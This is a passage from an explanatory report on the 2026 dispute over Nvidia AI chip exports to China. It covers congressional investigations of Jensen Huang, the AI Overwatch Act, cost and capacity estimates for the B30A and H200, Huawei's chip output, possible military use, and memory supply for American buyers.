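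Moolenaar is working with Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, who chair the House committees on foreign affairs and intelligence, to investigate allegations that Nvidia products were smuggled on a mass scale and diverted to the Chinese military. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), the three said that the Nvidia board's "brief internal investigation" did not settle the national security questions.

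House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Moolenaar and Mast released the transcript of the sworn interview three days later, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Moolenaar said afterwards that Huang had been "very naive" about China and that it was hard to believe how little Huang said he knew about Chinese espionage.

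At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

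In his written statement, Huang denied giving Alice Huang any sensitive or confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. That answers the charge of knowingly helping smugglers, but Nvidia could have been wrong about a customer. Huang said the company would keep investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia has created the position of chief compliance officer and developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. It will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

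The inquiry is mainly about illegal routes to China, whereas the B30A would have been sold there under licence. It still matters to the argument for licensed sales because BIS relies partly on exporters to check who their customers are.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The scandal gave new momentum to the AI Overwatch Act, which would put the ban on Blackwell sales into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill soon after the January rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with Warren as co-lead, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). In July he got it into the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill.

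The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says the bill affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months. For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department could not issue blanket approvals and would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal.

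The AI Overwatch Act got past the stage at which negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader who had to consent, and he did so on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. The same package would also include two related bills, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

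None of the three was law on 5 December 2026, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. Trump has also repeatedly said he favours keeping Blackwell and Rubin from China.

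The ban would probably cover the B30A. Banks's office says the bill codifies the controls in the January rule, and the chip's estimated TPP is above that rule's limit. The administration could now reverse its refusal by changing its own policy, as it did for the H20 and the H200. The act would prevent that for at least 18 months. Bessent had suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell in one to two years, and the ban would still be in force when that period ended.

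## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Moolenaar and Nvidia disagree on whether selling American chips to China would hold Huawei back, help China's military or leave American buyers short. The B30A also raises the question of whether halving a chip's computing power makes it safer to sell. Nvidia never sold the B30A, so most of the evidence comes from estimates made before the decision. The closest thing to a test is the H200, which Trump approved for sale to China in December 2025.

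### Halving the chip

Trump's suggestion to cut Blackwell's performance by 30% to 50% was based on the assumption that a weaker chip would be less of a risk. Adamson and colleagues reply that AI developers train models on large clusters, so a buyer can make up for half-strength chips by using twice as many. They also estimated how much the extra chips would cost.

Matching a cluster of B300 servers with B30A servers would cost 24% more, which the study's summary rounds to about 20%. Two eight-chip B30A servers would do the work of one B300 server. At estimated prices of $293,000 per B30A server and $530,000 per B300 server, the pair would cost 1.1 times as much. Networking costs would double along with the number of chips, while energy costs would fall to 0.8 times the B300 level. In clusters that developers have used for leading models, servers make up about 71% of the cost, networking 19%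 and energy 10%, so the total would be 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times the cost of the B300 cluster.

The server prices and power use are guesses based on how the H20 compares with the H200. The power assumption makes little difference, since the extra cost would be 26% if a B30A server drew exactly half as much power as a B300 server. The price assumption matters more. If Nvidia charged half the B300's price for each chip ($26,500 instead of the reported $22,500), the extra cost would be about 38%. Even a 38% increase is a modest obstacle for a government willing to subsidise its AI companies.

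The estimate also assumes that a B30A cluster would use its chips as efficiently as a B300 cluster. Adamson and colleagues expect this because the two chips have a similar ratio of computing speed to memory speed. But Nvidia also sells Blackwell in racks of 72 chips, and a rack of B30As would have half the computing power of a rack of B300s, so a large training run would depend more on the slower links between racks. Tests on real hardware would settle the question, and the Chinese companies that reportedly received samples may have run some.

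If buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, the quantity sold matters most. Adamson and colleagues modelled how much more new AI computing power the United States would gain than China in 2026 under nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Chips reaching China | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | None | 31x | Same scenario |
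| Exports banned, smuggling | 4% of US companies' output | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Conservative B30A sales | 26% of Nvidia's output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Baseline B30A sales | 45% of Nvidia's output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Aggressive sales by all US chip companies | 45% of their output | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

(For the aggressive case with growing supply, the study's text gives 31% instead of 45%. Only 45% produces the result of 1.6, and 31% is China's share once output has grown.)

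The calculation starts with American companies making the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, three quarters of which stay in the United States, and Chinese companies making 167,000. That gives the American-to-Chinese ratio of 31. Because China's own output is so small, almost any large import changes the ratio dramatically, and whether supply can grow matters much less.

The results therefore depend mainly on how many chips China buys. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45% comes from Chinese stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024. Neither figure measures demand for the B30A or allows for a cap on licensed quantities. Even the conservative case means about 2.26 million B30As, worth $51 billion at the reported price. Huang valued China's whole AI market at $50 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China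 will help the US* (2026).

The figure of 31 also depends on the unrealistic assumption that no chips are smuggled. In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of tighter controls, Feith (2026) cites estimates that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity.

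Nanos and colleagues rely partly on a gap in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The gap alone shows only that servers travel through other countries, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The category also includes ordinary servers, but they infer that many contain AI chips because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. If smuggling on this scale continues under a ban, the fairer comparison is between a US advantage of 11 or 12 times without B30A sales and 4 times or less with them.

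H200 sales have been far below the study's scenarios. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026, equivalent to roughly 44,000 to 60,000 H200s at 2025 prices of $40,000 to $55,000 each. A year of sales at that rate would give China only 4% to 6% of the computing power in the study's conservative B30A scenario.

Beijing, however, was restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Their total processing performance (TPP) equals that of about 158,000 B300s, nearly as much as Adamson and colleagues expected China to produce in all of 2026. Delivering them would cut the US advantage, assuming no smuggling, from 31 times to about 16 times, so the danger the study describes is real if Beijing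 lets the chips in.

### Huawei's output and the effect of sales

Huang still argues, as he told Congress in December 2026, that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. But Nvidia's sales can hold Huawei back only if they take customers from it. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei.

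In June 2025, BIS head Kessler said he expected Huawei to make 200,000 advanced chips that year, too few to meet demand, but warned that China was catching up quickly, according to the Reuters report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. His estimate, equivalent to 40,000 B300s, is the lowest of five that Adamson and colleagues collected, and the highest is equivalent to 146,000. For 2026, they cite forecasts of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 310,000 to 800,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

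In his July letter, Moolenaar compared 14 million American chips with Huawei's 200,000 (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The 14 million is unlikely to be a count of physical chips, because Adamson and colleagues estimate that Nvidia sold only about 3.7 million in 2025. It nearly matches their figure for American chip companies' total production, 13.9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts one powerful chip as several H100s. Their study appeared three months after his letter, so it wasn't his source, but he may have used a similar estimate.

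Correcting the comparison hardly changes the ratio, which is 69 to 1 instead of the 70 to 1 given by Moolenaar's own figures. About a quarter of American companies' production goes to other countries, leaving 10.4 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's 200,000 chips are equal to about 152,000. The American lead is still very large, about 19 to 1, with the highest estimate of Huawei's output.

White House officials reportedly rated Huawei's capabilities more highly when they approved the H200 for sale to China. They focused on CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. They also considered forecasts that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Moolenaar quoted both points from a Bloomberg report in his letter to Lutnick of 12 December 2025, published by the Select Committee on the CCP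 (2025), and disputed the officials' conclusion.

He accepted that CloudMatrix beats the Nvidia system but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. The chips' rated performance supports the comparison, since 384 Huawei chips at 12,032 TPP each total 4.62 million and 72 B300s total 4.32 million. The Huawei system also uses much more electricity for the same work, but China's main constraint is chips, and Huawei uses up its limited supply faster by putting so many in each system.

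Moolenaar also wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could produce Huawei's 910C at scale, "or even at all". The research firm TechInsights had found that the chip's main components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Adamson and colleagues estimated that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only 275,000 910Cs, so making millions would require foreign or stockpiled memory.

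Even if the White House forecast was right, three million 910Cs would equal about 600,000 B300s, or 9% of American companies' expected production. McGuire's projection also assumes Huawei output well above public estimates, with 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% because Nvidia's output grows faster.

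By late 2026 Huawei was doing better in its home market, though it still lacked supply. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed 50% of the market by July, while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that it could not meet demand, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports. Eric Xu of Huawei then said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), although the company acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. The Ascend 950PR, Huawei's newest chip in June, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Feith.

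Huawei's share has grown, as Huang predicted. But in 2026 Beijing was largely responsible for keeping the H200 out, after Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Among Huang's critics, Adamson and colleagues expected Beijing's restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow, but a year later Beijing was still limiting a much better chip than the H20.

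Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, or Chinese companies may be getting better chips by other routes, as Feith suggests. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that limited H200 purchases relieve the shortage while China prepares to switch to its own chips. These explanations are all consistent with Beijing's decision to let in a few tens of thousands of chips.

For now, the evidence favours Moolenaar's side on the short-term effect, because a company that cannot meet demand has few sales to lose. Huang's longer-term point about software is harder to test because Beijing has not yet let Nvidia sell freely. It would gain support if Huawei's orders fell, or developers stopped adapting their models to Ascend, when Nvidia chips were freely available.

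### Military use

Huang said in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips. Moolenaar answered in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, which was based on documents given to the Select Committee. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, helping it adjust its algorithms and software to get more performance from H800 chips, which BIS restricted in 2023.

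The letter cites an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report to connect DeepSeek with the Chinese military. According to AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026), the report drew on PLA procurement documents and concluded that the military was using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI systems and planned to use them across its operations. Nvidia replied that Chinese-made chips could meet all of China's military needs, "with millions to spare", and that the Chinese military had no reason to depend on American technology.

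Nvidia's reply is about the Chinese military running American chips, while Moolenaar's evidence is about the military using a model that a civilian company developed on them. Both could be right, because the PLA does not need Nvidia hardware to benefit from DeepSeek, whose R1 model anyone can download.

The claim about "millions to spare" is doubtful. Huawei obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through 2024, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, and most estimates of its later output are in the hundreds of thousands a year. Commercial developers are also short of chips. The more limited claim, that Chinese supply could meet the military's needs, is plausible if Beijing gives the military priority.

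Moolenaar wrote that nothing in the public record had marked DeepSeek as a military contractor and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial partner, so his letter does not show that Nvidia knowingly helped the PLA. He argued that checking Chinese customers for military ties cannot work because Chinese policy deliberately merges civilian and military development and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. He asked Lutnick to strictly enforce the H200 rule's ban on military use, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether".

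A strict test of who uses the chips goes further than Moolenaar's rolling threshold, which would let China buy chips slightly better than its own. If no seller can tell civilian buyers from military ones, some of those chips will reach the PLA too, and a strict test could block every sale. The threshold would instead limit how much the chips help the PLA.

Some evidence also suggests that chips have gone more directly to institutions with military links. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. Feith cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the PLA. Licensed sales raise a similar concern because Washington approved Alibaba as an H200 customer although the Department of War lists it as a Chinese military company,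 as Moolenaar noted in the interview released by the House Select Committee on China. The listing does not show what Alibaba does with the chips.

Huang was once certain that China was not training weapons with American chips, but he did not repeat that assurance when House members questioned him in December 2026, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). The location checks that the Chip Security Act is meant to introduce could show whether exported chips end up at a military site, but not whether a commercial data centre is doing work for the PLA. To judge how much American chips add to the military's AI, investigators would also need to know how good it would be without them, and no public evidence measures that.

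### Supply for American buyers

Nvidia denies that its sales to China leave American customers short. Moolenaar questioned this in a 14 January 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2026). He welcomed the new rule requiring exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient, but doubted that Nvidia could meet it during a worldwide memory shortage.

The H200 uses HBM3E, a high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia also needs for its best Blackwell chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three leading memory makers, expected the memory shortage to last through 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Moolenaar concluded that filling the remaining orders would use memory that could have gone into chips for American customers.

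Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so making another 1.3 million would take about 1.5 billion gigabits, roughly 5% of the 30 billion that the research firm TrendForce expected the industry to ship in 2026. Selling existing stock would use no new memory, although American customers might have wanted those chips too.

The Institute for Progress found that factories and memory suppliers had more orders for 2026 than they could fill, with some customers offering to pay double. Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. The Institute takes this as evidence of a direct trade-off between Chinese and American supply, and infers that the 250,000 H200s already made for China probably used capacity that could have served the United States. The inference is reasonable, but the move also shows that Nvidia could put American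 orders first when they competed with Chinese ones.

Nvidia delivered far fewer than two million H200s, so American buyers avoided the worst case. The effect of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is harder to assess. They took little supply from American customers if they came from old stock, but if Nvidia made them for China, they used scarce memory and factory time and then sat unused.

The B30A would have created a more direct conflict because it would probably have used the same processor dies and memory as the B300. If supply is fixed, sales in Adamson and colleagues' conservative scenario would reduce the computing power available to American buyers by 16%, and sales in their baseline scenario would reduce it by 28%. If supply can grow, American buyers would lose nothing. The shortages of early 2026 make fixed supply the more realistic assumption for that year. Nvidia's delivery times for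 American orders and its records of how it divides memory and factory capacity between products would show how much customers actually lost. BIS could ask for both when it reviews a licence.
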